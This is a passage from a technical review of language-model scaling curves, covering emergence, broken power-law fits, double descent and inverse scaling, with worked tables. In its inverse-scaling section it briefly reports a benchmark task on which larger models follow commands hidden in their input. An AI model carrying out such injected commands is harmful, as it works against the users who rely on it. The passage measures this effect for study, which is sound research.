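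The formula's constants are more informative than the number of breaks. A curve that matches the description by Wei and colleagues starts at the level of random guessing and has c0 near zero, a large positive c1 and a small f. These properties vary by degree, so they measure suddenness on a scale instead of giving a yes-or-no label. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, similarly scored each task for "linearity" and "breakthroughness", but without fitting breaks. None of these scales measures unpredictability, which depends on what forecasters could have known from the smaller models.

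### How the score can create the jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that reported jumps come from the researchers' choice of measure, not from a fundamental change in the models. Suppose an answer is ten tokens (words or parts of words) long and earns credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^10. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which is less than double, the score rises from 0.001 to 0.35.

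The same thing happens when the underlying loss follows a plain power law. Let the loss per token be ℓ = (x/x0)^(-0.5), where x0 is a constant. The probability of a correct token is then e^(-ℓ), and the probability of a correct ten-token answer is e^(-10ℓ).

| x/x0 | Loss per token | Token right | Ten-token answer right | Expected wrong tokens in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.368 | 0.00005 | 6.3 |
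| 10 | 0.316 | 0.729 | 0.042 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.969 | 0.729 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.10 |

The error on whole answers, 1 − e^(-10ℓ), has a break and an inflection even though the loss ℓ has neither. The error is close to 1 at small x and close to 10ℓ at large x, so it starts flat and then becomes a power law with the same exponent as the loss. On linear axes, the inflection is at x = 11·x0, where about 5% of the answers are right. Fitting a BNSL to this error would produce a break that comes from the scoring rule.

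In this simple model, all-or-nothing scoring explains why an improvement arrives late better than it explains why it is abrupt. The columns for one token and for ten contain the same numbers, two rows apart. Requiring ten correct tokens instead of one moves the curve to the right by a factor of 10^(1/c), or 100 here, but does not make it any steeper on a logarithmic x-axis. For any answer length, going from 10% to 90% correct takes about a 22^(1/c)-fold increase in x, or 480-fold for c = 0.5. That rise can easily look like a jump if the models in a study differ in size by factors of ten or more. But a rise completed within a single factor of ten would need an exponent of about 1.3, far above the usual exponents for pretraining loss.

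A pass mark can also make gradual improvement look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a benchmark that reports only the share of cases in which a continuous score exceeds a threshold. If the scores are normally distributed, the average has to rise by about 2.6 standard deviations for that share to go from 10% to 90%. When the scores vary less, a smaller rise in the average produces the same jump. The book recommends replacing exact-match accuracy with a continuous score where possible, separating questions by difficulty and varying the prompts before calling anything emergent.

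Quanta Magazine reported that Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the scores on addition problems with ones that gave credit for partly correct sequences of digits, and found that performance improved gradually as models got larger.

### Jumps that survive a change of score

Multiple-choice tests provide a different check, because the whole answer can be a single letter. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) scored partly trained models on two such tests, MMLU and C-Eval. They measured accuracy, the probability given to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which squares the gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes. All three stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and then improved. Du and colleagues therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss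 lack it and models with a lower loss have it, in a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025).

Their result shows that continuous scores do not always remove a plateau. It is weaker evidence about whether improvement is sudden, because their x-axis is loss rather than compute. If loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.05, a typical value in the survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, a 10% fall in loss takes about eight times the compute. A bend that looks sharp when plotted against loss can therefore be spread over a large increase in compute.

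Variation between seeds can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models on addition and tested them on longer sums than those in training. At many model sizes, the scores formed a high cluster and a low cluster, depending on the seed. With one seed per size, a curve looks sudden if one model falls in the low cluster and the next in the high one, and smooth if both fall in the same cluster. The study found seeds that produced each kind of curve. Averaging over seeds may therefore remove a sharp break fitted to single runs, though the smooth average may not describe any individual model.

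Recent papers disagree about how much of the sudden improvement the choice of score explains. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) says that apparent emergence largely disappears under continuous measures. It cites a correlation of about −0.95 between models' error in predicting text and their benchmark performance, across 31 models and 12 benchmarks. Individual tasks could still jump despite such a strong correlation. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the warning about thresholds but still reports discontinuities in continuous measures. The latest review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases but not all, since sharp transitions also appear during training in the losses on single examples and in models' internal representations.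 It is still unknown which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in internal mechanism.

A fitted break describes a particular score. If the break disappears when the same models are scored on a continuous scale, it came from the first score. If it stays, the scoring rule is a less likely cause, but the random seeds or the choice of x-axis could still have produced it.

### Dating a slowdown in training

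A break can be useful as a measurement even if nobody extrapolates from it. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used one in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* to locate the point in training at which a language model's loss starts falling more slowly. They call this slowdown loss deceleration. Here x is the number of training steps and c1 is negative. The slowdown would count as emergence under the definition that includes any break.

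They trained six models with 14 million to 472 million parameters for 262,144 steps each, and added the published training curves of two larger models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. After smoothing each curve, they fitted a one-break BNSL with the parameter *a* fixed at 0, which made the fits more stable.

| Model | Break (step) | Loss at the corner | Exponent before | Exponent after | Width f | Fit error |
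|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,900 | 4.05 | 0.17 | 0.013 | 0.20 | 0.011 |
| 37M | 5,900 | 3.60 | 0.20 | 0.016 | 0.24 | 0.015 |
| 78M | 5,900 | 3.38 | 0.21 | 0.020 | 0.29 | 0.014 |
| 144M | 6,000 | 3.25 | 0.21 | 0.023 | 0.34 | 0.015 |
| 285M | 5,300 | 3.14 | 0.22 | 0.025 | 0.44 | 0.013 |
| 472M | 4,600 | 3.16 | 0.23 | 0.035 | 0.39 | 0.014 |
| OLMo-1B | 3,700 | 2.86 | 0.27 | 0.034 | 0.76 | 0.008 |
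| OLMo-7B | 4,600 | 2.64 | 0.28 | 0.053 | 0.76 | 0.008 |

The fit error is the root standard log error, computed on the fitted curves themselves, so it does not test extrapolation. For the smallest model, doubling the number of steps cuts the loss by 11% before the break and by 0.9% after it. For OLMo-7B, the figures are 18% and 3.6%. Larger models generally reach a lower loss before the slowdown and improve faster afterwards. Mircea and colleagues use these quantities to express the final loss at step T as

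L_T ≈ L_d·(t_d/T)^r

where t_d is the break, L_d the loss at the corner and r the exponent after the break. The result is typically within 1% of the measured loss.

The slowdown is too abrupt to be just the flattening that any limiting value causes. With a fixed at 0, that flattening would have to show up as a break, but an M2 curve written this way has a width of 1/c0, which would be 5.9 for the smallest model and 3.6 for OLMo-7B. The fitted widths are much smaller, at 0.20 and 0.76. The exponents after the break are harder to interpret because they may partly reflect each model's approach to its own lowest possible loss.

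The widths also show that the slowdown is not always abrupt. By the 81^f rule, 80% of the change in slope takes a 2.4-fold increase in steps for the smallest model but a 28-fold increase for the two OLMo models. When the bend is that wide, the corner is a poor guide to the actual loss. At step 4,600, the corner for OLMo-7B is at a loss of 2.64, but the fitted curve is at about 2.96.

The break location depends on the training procedure as well as on model size. Mircea and colleagues attribute the late break of OLMo-7B to its longer warm-up, the initial period in which updates gradually get larger. They also compared optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into updates, at 144 million parameters. The break came at step 1,569 with Muon and at step 5,650 with the standard AdamW.

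Their proposed mechanism is zero-sum learning, in which an update that improves the predictions of some tokens makes others worse. They measure the cancellation as

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓ_i| / Σ |Δℓ_i|

where Δℓ_i is the change in loss on token i. If half the tokens improve by 1.0 and the other half worsen by 0.9, D is about 0.95, and only 5% of the total movement remains as progress. The overall change in loss equals the average size of the changes times 1 − D. During the slowdown, the average size fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which reduces progress by a factor of 1.5, while D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which reduces it by a factor of 10.

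Mircea and colleagues trace this cancellation to the gradients, which give the direction in which each token's loss would change fastest. Gradients for different tokens increasingly opposed one another, and after the break, a linear approximation based on them closely matched the actual changes in loss. Larger models had more parameters on which the gradients aligned, which may explain their faster progress from then on. The study did not test whether directly reducing this opposition would remove the slowdown, and its experiments cover only transformer language models.

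In one of the paper's side results, OLMo-1B after its break usually did better on downstream tasks than OLMo-7B did at the same loss before or during its own break. If this result holds, pretraining loss alone does not determine which abilities a model has, which is relevant to defining emergence by loss.

### Two power laws in compute

*Logarithmic-time Schedules* used a bend to find out whether new optimisers improve the exponent of the scaling curve or only lower the whole curve. It compared five optimisers on models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. With a single power law plus a limiting value, the answer depended on the highest limiting value the study allowed. Raising this cap increased the fitted exponent for AdamW from 0.048 to 0.074.

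The study therefore turned to its sum of two power laws in compute, C, plus a limiting value. Call the larger exponent p and the smaller one q. For AdamW, the share of variation accounted for rose from 0.9971 to 0.99996. But the paper reports different exponents in different places:

| Where the AdamW exponents appear | Parameters counted in C | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables of the main fit | All | 0.211 | 0.030 |
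| Caption comparing the two formulas | All | 0.191 | 0.027 |
| Table with the alternative count | Without embeddings | 0.125 | 0.034 |
| Closing discussion | Not stated | about 0.115 | about 0.032 |

The range of 0.110 to 0.123 for p comes from the running text, but the table it discusses lists 0.211 to 0.218. With the table's AdamW values, the equivalent break has a width of 5.5, and 80% of the slope change is spread over more than ten orders of magnitude of compute instead of more than fifteen. The smaller exponent is 0.029 or 0.030 for every optimiser in the main fit, which supports the study's conclusion that the new optimisers mainly shift the curve.

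The first two rows of the table describe nearly the same curve. With the other fitted constants included, they give losses of 3.718 and 3.719 at the smallest scale and 2.512 and 2.513 at the largest, so the data cannot determine the exponents to two digits. In the main fit, the two power-law terms are equal at less than 1/2,000 of the smallest model's compute, so the steeper term is always the smaller one in the experiments. The slope of the excess loss goes from about −0.066 to −0.040 over the measured range and reaches neither fitted exponent. The study suggests that a single exponent near 0.05, as reported in much of the literature, may be an average over such a bend.

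Some of the bend comes from how the study counts compute. Its main fit includes the embedding parameters, which convert tokens to and from the model's internal vectors. These make up about 85% of the smallest model and 10% of the largest, so including them shifts the small models much further right on the compute axis than the large ones. Without them, a single power law accounts for 99.98% of the variation for AdamW, and a sum of two power laws fits no better.

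## Double descent: error that rises and falls again

In double descent, test error (the error on examples kept out of training) falls, rises to a peak and falls again. Belkin and colleagues named the pattern in 2018, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to work by Manfred Opper about three decades earlier. The pattern complicates scaling laws because a larger model, a longer training run or a bigger dataset can temporarily make performance worse.

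### The interpolation threshold

The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, where a model is barely able to fit its training data exactly. A small example shows what goes wrong there. Suppose the true rule is y = x1 + x2, and there are two training examples, (1, 1) with y = 2 and (1, 1.01) with y = 2.01. A linear model with two coefficients has only one exact fit, which gives the correct coefficients, 1 and 1. If a measurement error turns 2.01 into 2.11, the only exact fit has coefficients −9 and 11. An error of 0.1 in one label moves each coefficient by 10 because the two inputs are nearly identical.

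If we add a third feature that doesn't affect y and happens to be 1 in the first example and −1 in the second, infinitely many sets of three coefficients fit both examples. The set with the smallest sum of squares is about 1.02, 1.03 and −0.05, which is close to the truth even though it reproduces the wrong label exactly. Gradient descent, the usual training method, finds this smallest solution if it starts from zero. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) prove this for linear regression in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*.

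The peak comes mostly from variance, the part of the error that depends on which training examples the model happened to see. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, suggest that deep networks behave similarly, with effectively one network that fits the data at the threshold and many beyond it, among which training can settle on a better-behaved one. In one of their experiments, a vote among five networks, each trained with its own random label errors, helped most near the threshold, as it should if variance causes the peak. Deep networks still lack a complete theory, according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026).

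### Crossing the threshold by size, time or data

Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18 image classifiers of different widths on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They gave 15% of the training images a random wrong label, trained each network for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data) and averaged the results over five random seeds. As width grew, test error fell, rose to a peak near the width at which the networks began to fit the training set, and fell again. With clean labels, test error on CIFAR-10 showed only a plateau, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it still peaked. Wrong labels, additional examples and random changes to the images all make a training set harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards larger networks.

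A large network can also cross the threshold during training. With 20% wrong labels, the test error of large ResNets fell, rose and fell again over time. For medium-sized networks, which barely fitted the training data by the end, it fell and then rose, and for small ones it only fell. Double descent over training time is less general than double descent by model size. The paper's summary of its experiments lists it only for settings with added wrong labels. Tests in several settings with clean labels, including machine translation, did not find it.

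More data raises the threshold, since a larger training set takes a larger model to fit. For transformers that translated German into English, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 18,000 samples generally lowered the test loss, but raised it at some widths because the peak had moved there.

To cover all three cases, Nakkiran and colleagues define effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches roughly zero training error. They expect unusual behaviour when that number is close to the actual number of training examples. Their hypothesis is loose near this threshold, where it matters most, because it allows error to rise or fall and they don't specify how close the two numbers must be.

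Parameter count alone does not determine where test error peaks. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) studied a fine-tuning method that trains small matrices added to a network, whose size is set by their rank. With only the output layer trained, the network had 19,300 trainable parameters for 5,000 examples but reached only 67% training accuracy. With the matrices added, it first fitted the training data at rank 24, and test error peaked at rank 64. Training for 80 epochs instead of 40 moved the peak to rank 32.

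### Two breaks make a peak

BNSL produces this shape with two breaks, one where the fall turns into a rise and one where the rise turns back. With c0 = 0.3, c1 = −0.5 and c2 = 0.6, the three segments have exponents 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4. Setting a = 0, b = 1, break locations of 100 and 1,000 and both widths to 0.2 gives

y = x^(-0.3)·(1 + (x/100)^5)^0.1·(1 + (x/1000)^5)^(-0.12)

| x | y | Slope on logarithmic axes |
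|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | −0.30 |
| 108 | 0.269 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.345 | +0.18 |
| 871 | 0.369 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.366 | −0.10 |
| 2,670 | 0.269 | −0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.158 | −0.40 |

The error reaches a local minimum at x = 108, rises to a peak at x = 871, and does not fall back to the earlier minimum until about x = 2,670. If x can go no higher than 2,000, stopping at 108 therefore gives a lower error than continuing to 2,000.

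Caballero and colleagues tested BNSL on the translation transformers from *Deep Double Descent*. In one plot, x is model width, and they fitted a two-break BNSL to the narrower models and held out the widest. In the other, x is the number of training samples, and they fitted a BNSL to the smaller datasets and held out the largest. They report accurate extrapolation in both cases but show only plots, without an error score. A fit can locate the second break only if the data reach it, so the fitted widths in the first plot must have extended at least to the peak. The held-out widths therefore test how well BNSL continues the second descent, but not whether it could have predicted that descent from the rise.

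Caballero and colleagues add that using the number of parameters instead of network width would give the same results because the two are proportional. But the size of most weight matrices in these transformers grows with the square of the network width. The conclusion still holds approximately, since BNSL keeps its form if x is replaced by a power of x. If the number of parameters grows as network width to the power k, each exponent is divided by k and the width of each break is multiplied by k.

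Some curves need more than two breaks. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes earlier theoretical work that found a second peak where the number of parameters grows as the square of the number of samples. BNSL needs two more breaks for each extra peak, so a curve with two peaks requires four breaks and 15 constants.

### A peak that BNSL cannot reproduce

Linear regression has an exact answer to compare with. Let n be the number of examples, p the number of coefficients, σ² the variance of the noise in the labels and r² the sum of the squared true coefficients. For independent features of equal variance, Hastie and colleagues derive the test error in the limit where n and p are both large. Above the unavoidable noise, it is

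σ²·p/(n − p) if n is greater than p

r²·(1 − n/p) + σ²·n/(p − n) if n is less than p

The first expression is all variance. In the second, r²·(1 − n/p) is the part of the true rule that the model misses because n examples determine only n of the p directions, and the rest is variance. Both expressions grow without limit as n approaches p.

If p varies and the model always contains every relevant feature, the error rises from the start, so there is no first descent. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies the case where n varies, and there the full pattern appears if r² is greater than σ². The table uses r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25. Its last column is for ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared coefficients, with the best penalty strength.

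| n/p | Error without a penalty | Error with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.833 | 0.809 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.640 |
| 0.9 | 2.35 | 0.431 |
| 0.99 | 24.8 | 0.394 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.390 |
| 1.01 | 25.0 | 0.387 |
| 1.1 | 2.50 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.175 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.027 |

No BNSL with finite constants and positive widths can match the middle column near n = p. The curve is finite at every positive x because each of its factors is, and its slope on logarithmic axes can never exceed the combined size of c0 and the changes c_i. In the exact solution, that slope averages −27 between n/p = 1.1 and 1.01, and −257 between 1.01 and 1.001. A BNSL could pass through measurements at any of these ratios, but the height and steepness of its peak would depend mainly on how close the nearest measurement was to the threshold.

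The form still captures the error's fall, rise and second fall, the position of the peak, and the final power law. For n much larger than p, the error is close to σ²·p/n, which has exponent 1. A fit to data closer to the peak would overestimate that exponent, because the average exponent between n/p = 2 and 10 is still 1.37.

Measured peaks in neural networks are finite, so the infinite peak matters little for practical curve fitting. It matters more in theory, because Caballero and colleagues suggest that smoothly broken power laws may be the true form for all systems involving neural networks. Linear regression is a neural network with one layer and no nonlinearity, and its exact curve does not have that form.

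### Regularisation can remove the peak

The values in the last column of the table decrease from top to bottom. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved that, for Gaussian data of this kind, adding examples never increases the expected test error if the ridge penalty is the best one. In their notation the best strength is p·σ²/r², which is the same for every n and equals 125 in their simulation with 500 coefficients. They proved a matching result for model size, using models that are given a random projection of the features. The penalty rules out extreme solutions such as the −9 and 11 in the example above, but the model no longer fits every label exactly.

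They then trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 with clean labels for a million steps each. With little or no weight decay, the equivalent penalty for networks, test error rose to a peak and then fell as the networks grew, but when weight decay was tuned for each size, test error fell across almost the whole range. The best weight decay differed between sizes, so a scaling study that tunes it once on a small network and keeps it fixed may still find a peak.

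Early stopping, which ends training where held-out loss is lowest, has a similar effect. It removed the peak in many of the *Deep Double Descent* experiments, and with early stopping, more data never increased test error in those experiments. But for ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, test error still peaked as model size grew, even with clean labels and the best stopping time.

Tuning the penalty does not guarantee that more examples will reduce error for every kind of data. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a two-feature problem in which one feature is noiseless and the other, which appears in 2% of examples, has very noisy labels. Even with the best ridge penalty for each sample size, going from one example to two raised the expected error slightly, from below 8.157 to above 8.179, which rules out a general theorem that more examples never hurt.

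In the regression example, changing the penalty removes both breaks while the task, data and model stay the same. The breaks in a double-descent curve therefore depend on the training recipe, including its regularisation and stopping rule, and a fit made under one recipe may not apply under another.

### Repeated text in language models

Double descent generally does not appear in the main scaling studies of language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping and the training method may explain its absence. Models can reach the threshold when they are trained many times on the same small body of text, as several recent studies have done.

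Fraij and Dauncey (2025), in *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency*, trained transformers of many widths on about 302,000 tokens of Shakespeare. Some predicted the next token, and others were diffusion models, which learn to restore masked tokens. Test loss began to rise with width only after 21 epochs for the next-token models and 33 for the diffusion models. With early stopping, test loss levelled off as width grew, without a peak. Without early stopping, test loss stayed high beyond the peak, and neither type had a pronounced second descent, even with weight decay. Fraij and Dauncey suggest that the strong second descent seen in image classification may not occur in generative language models. However, the translation transformers of 2019 also generated text and did show a second descent, so its absence here may be due to the dataset or training recipe.

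Over training time, the usual finding is a fall followed by a rise:

- *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) found the lowest validation loss after roughly 9 to 14 epochs at a fixed model size, and earlier for larger models. Training loss kept falling. Averaging the outputs of several models reduced the later rise, which suggests that variance contributes to it.
- *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. The validation loss of a 134-million-parameter model reached 4.97 after about five epochs and climbed to 7.80 by epoch 32. Replacing some tokens with random ones cut the rise from 2.83 to 1.58. The study used one seed for this test.
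- *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) fitted a power law to the epoch at which loss is lowest, 4.5·(U/N)^0.51, where U is the number of different tokens and N the number of parameters. With a billion different tokens, this gives about 19, 26 and 40 epochs for models of 59, 31 and 14 million parameters. None of the three had turned upward by epoch 64, by the study's criterion of a rise of more than 0.002 bits per byte.

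The last result is a warning about extrapolating the location of a break, even when that location itself seems to follow a power law.

Repetition can also produce a peak when only part of the data repeats. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) held the repeated share of training tokens at about 10% and varied the number of distinct tokens in that share. In the study's regression model, with the number of repeats fixed, the damage is greatest when the pool of repeated tokens is of intermediate size, and that size is larger for larger models.

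A second descent could still come after the point where these studies stopped training. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) reports that double descent began at 7,000 epochs in one fully connected network, more than a hundred times the length of the 64-epoch runs. The type of network may also matter. In *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, a ResNet and a transformer were trained from scratch in the same way, and only the ResNet completed the second descent.

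### Extrapolating from the rise

If the data end while error is rising, the last segment of a fitted BNSL has a negative exponent, so the curve keeps rising indefinitely. Suppose someone measures the worked example only up to x = 500 and recovers its first two segments perfectly. Their one-break curve predicts 0.63 at x = 10,000, where the true value is 0.158, and 1.00 at x = 100,000, where the true value is 0.063. If y is an error rate, 1.00 means that every answer is wrong, and any larger x gives an impossible value above 1.

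Lee and colleagues found this behaviour when they fitted BNSL to the early parts of real double-descent curves. Across 16 such curves, BNSL still had an average RMSLE of 0.047, about half that of M4 (0.091), the best of the formulas that cannot reverse. Their own neural network, trained on artificial curves in which every rise eventually reverses, scored 0.034.

They argue that real curves usually turn down again. That is reasonable to expect of the image classifiers and translation models in *Deep Double Descent*, but it does not fit the language models trained on repeated text well. On the Korean corpus, loss rose and had still not recovered by epoch 32.

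## Performance that worsens with size, and then recovers

Inverse scaling is performance that gets worse as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) defines it more narrowly, as task performance that gets worse while the loss on the original training objective gets better. In U-shaped scaling, performance falls and then recovers as models grow. In inverted-U scaling, it improves and then declines. These names describe plots of accuracy, so on a plot of error the U becomes a hump, which looks like the peak in double descent.

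Double descent and inverse scaling have different causes. A double-descent peak comes from training and occurs at the interpolation threshold, the size where a model can barely fit its training data. In inverse scaling, larger models keep getting better at predicting text but do worse on a task because of what it requires. Rewording the prompt can make performance improve with size without any change to the models, but it can't move an interpolation threshold.

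### A task inside the task

NeQA, a set of multiple-choice questions containing a negation, shows how this happens. One question asks what a beagle is not a type of, and offers "dog" and the correct answer, "pigeon". According to McKenzie and colleagues, small models cannot handle the format and answer almost at random. Larger models can identify a beagle as a dog but ignore the "not", so they choose "dog" with high confidence. A still larger model might take account of the negation and answer correctly. The distractor task here is to answer as if the "not" were absent, which is easier than the true task and gives the opposite answer.

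A little algebra shows why accuracy falls below chance. Suppose a model answers the original question correctly with probability q, and switches its answer because of the "not" with probability n, independently of whether it knew the answer. Its accuracy on the negated question is

n·q + (1 − n)·(1 − q) = ½ + ½·(2n − 1)·(2q − 1)

While n is below ½, every gain in knowledge lowers the score.

| Original question right, q | Answer switched, n | Negated question right |
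|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, measured the two skills separately in GPT-3 models and a further-trained version of them. Accuracy on the original questions rose roughly linearly with model size, while the ability to tell a negated question from the original followed an S-shaped curve with a fairly sudden transition. The combined curve only falls if that transition occurs above the largest model size tested, only rises if it occurs below the smallest, and is U-shaped if it occurs in between.

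The prompt affected where the transition occurred. Three of four model families showed inverse scaling on plain questions, but all four improved with size when the prompt included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3 went from inverse to U-shaped to positive scaling as the prompts became more helpful. Zhang and colleagues drew their 100 test questions from those whose original versions showed clear improvement with size, so the pattern is cleaner than it would be on an arbitrary set.

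### From eleven declines to four

NeQA was one of eleven winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran to find tasks on which larger models perform worse. The organisers tested the 99 submissions on models of up to 280 billion parameters, including private models that contestants could not use while designing their tasks. Crowd workers agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time, so wrong labels do not explain the declines. Because the contest rewarded tasks that showed declines, its results cannot be used to estimate how common such declines are.

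McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winners by likely cause. Besides distractor tasks, they found cases where memorised text overrode the instructions. In Memo Trap, for example, the model has to give a famous quotation a new ending. The third cause was examples in the prompt that were correct but misleading. In Hindsight Neglect, the examples asked whether a bet was wise, and every wise bet happened to win. The fourth cause was imitation of human mistakes, such as errors in logic that are common in the training text.

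*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extended the range by running the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest of these has 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. Performance was U-shaped on six and improved with size throughout on one.

A fit to PaLM's three smaller models can show what a forecast from the earlier range would have predicted, since the 62-billion-parameter model used about half as much compute as the largest contest model. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The predictions come from fitting a power law in the number of parameters to the three smaller models' error, using least squares on logarithmic axes.

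| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B, predicted | 540B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 24 | 40.0 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 9 | 40.2 |
| Sig Figs (rounding numbers) | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 20 | 59.9 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 36 | 88.3 |
| Into the Unknown (choosing useful new information) | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 30 | 36.7 |
| Redefine (using a symbol's new meaning) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 46 | 44.1 |

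The forecast is 7 to 52 points too low in five rows and about right for Redefine. Between 1 and 62 billion parameters, scores fell by 14.0 points on Sig Figs and 14.8 on Redefine. With the next model, the Sig Figs score rose 33 points, while the Redefine score fell another 13. Nothing in the three earlier scores indicates this difference, and fitting a formula with an adjustable break to them would not have located the break.

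The tally of four, six and one also depends on how mixed results are classified. On Prompt Injection, which tests whether a model obeys a command hidden in its input, PaLM's loss rose from 0.3 to 1.8 and then 2.2 as the model grew, but fell to 1.7 at the largest size. Wei and colleagues count this as inverse scaling despite the final improvement. They count Memo Trap as U-shaped, although the largest model recovered only 9 of the 24 points lost.

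McKenzie and colleagues accept that trends often reverse but point out that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on Resisting Correction (copying a sentence without fixing its mistakes), Memo Trap and NeQA. The same is true of Modus Tollens, a logic task on which accuracy fell from 100% to 0% and then rose to 76%. The largest model beat the smallest on only two of the six U-shaped tasks, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect.

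They also expect recovery to depend on the cause. Distractor tasks and misleading examples should stop hurting performance once a model can do the harder task, but a larger model may rely even more on memorised text. GPT-4's results fit this only partly. It did well on Into the Unknown, a distractor task, and badly on Memo Trap, which tests reliance on memorised text, but it also did well on Modus Tollens, where the suspected cause was imitation of human errors.

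Performance can also improve with scale and then worsen. On the Prompt Injection task, loss in several model families fell until training compute reached about 10^21 operations, then rose. The smallest models could not follow the pattern in the examples, mid-sized ones could, and the largest began to carry out the injected command instead. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to predict the scale at which a given task will reverse.

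The shape of the PaLM curves also depended on the prompt. When the prompt included one solved example, the curves for the four remaining inverse-scaling tasks became U-shaped or flat. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on NeQA was 53.7%, 52.7%, 69.3% and 89.0% at the four model sizes. A break fitted to the plain-prompt results would therefore have depended on the prompt as well as the model.

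### More constants than model sizes

BNSL can represent all these shapes. If error starts at the level of random guessing, rises and then falls, the curve needs two breaks, with c0 = 0, a negative c1 and a c2 large enough to make the sum of the three positive. If the smallest model is already past the first break, the curve needs only one break. An inverted U also needs one. If performance declines from the smallest model onward and never recovers, a negative exponent is enough, with no breaks.

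The difficulty is that there are few data points. A one-break curve has six constants and a two-break curve has nine. Among the model families in the contest paper, GPT-2, GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM have four sizes each, Gopher has six, Anthropic's base models have eight and OPT has nine. Only the last two have enough sizes to fit a one-break curve with one size held out and still have more points than constants. None has enough to fit a full two-break curve with any size held out. Fixing the starting level at random guessing removes two constants, so a two-break fit to OPT with one size held out would have eight points for seven constants.

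Checkpoints from a single training run provide more data points, but they show how performance changes with training rather than with model size. McKenzie and colleagues evaluated 15 checkpoints of each Anthropic base model. On Resisting Correction, the largest model's accuracy fell, rose, and then fell again during its training run. A curve that turns twice needs at least two breaks and nine constants.

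### Opposite trends that cancel

Pooling models from many families is another way to get more points. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, did this with 56 models to explain the plateaus that precede sudden improvement. They scored each answer by

−(1 − p)²

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct option, after rescaling so that the probabilities of the listed options add up to 1. A perfect answer scores 0, and a uniform guess among four options scores −0.5625.

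They then sorted the questions by difficulty. On the hardest questions, the score fell with compute and later recovered. On the easiest, it rose, fell and rose again. Before the jump in overall performance, the two trends roughly cancelled out. If p falls from 0.25 to 0.10 on one question and rises from 0.25 to 0.40 on another, the average score changes only slightly, from −0.5625 to −0.585. Overall performance jumped at about the point where scores on the easy questions began to rise again.

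Their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models below the threshold where the jump begins:

1. Average each question's score over these models, rank the questions by that average, and divide them into easy, medium and hard thirds.
2. Fit the easy group's score with a polynomial of degree 5 in the logarithm of compute, and the hard group's with one of degree 2.
3. Extend both curves past the threshold and take their mean as the forecast for all questions. The medium group plays no part.
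4. Fit a straight line relating this score to accuracy among the smaller models, and use it to convert the forecast into accuracy.
5. Shift the result by a constant so that its average over the smaller models matches their true average accuracy.

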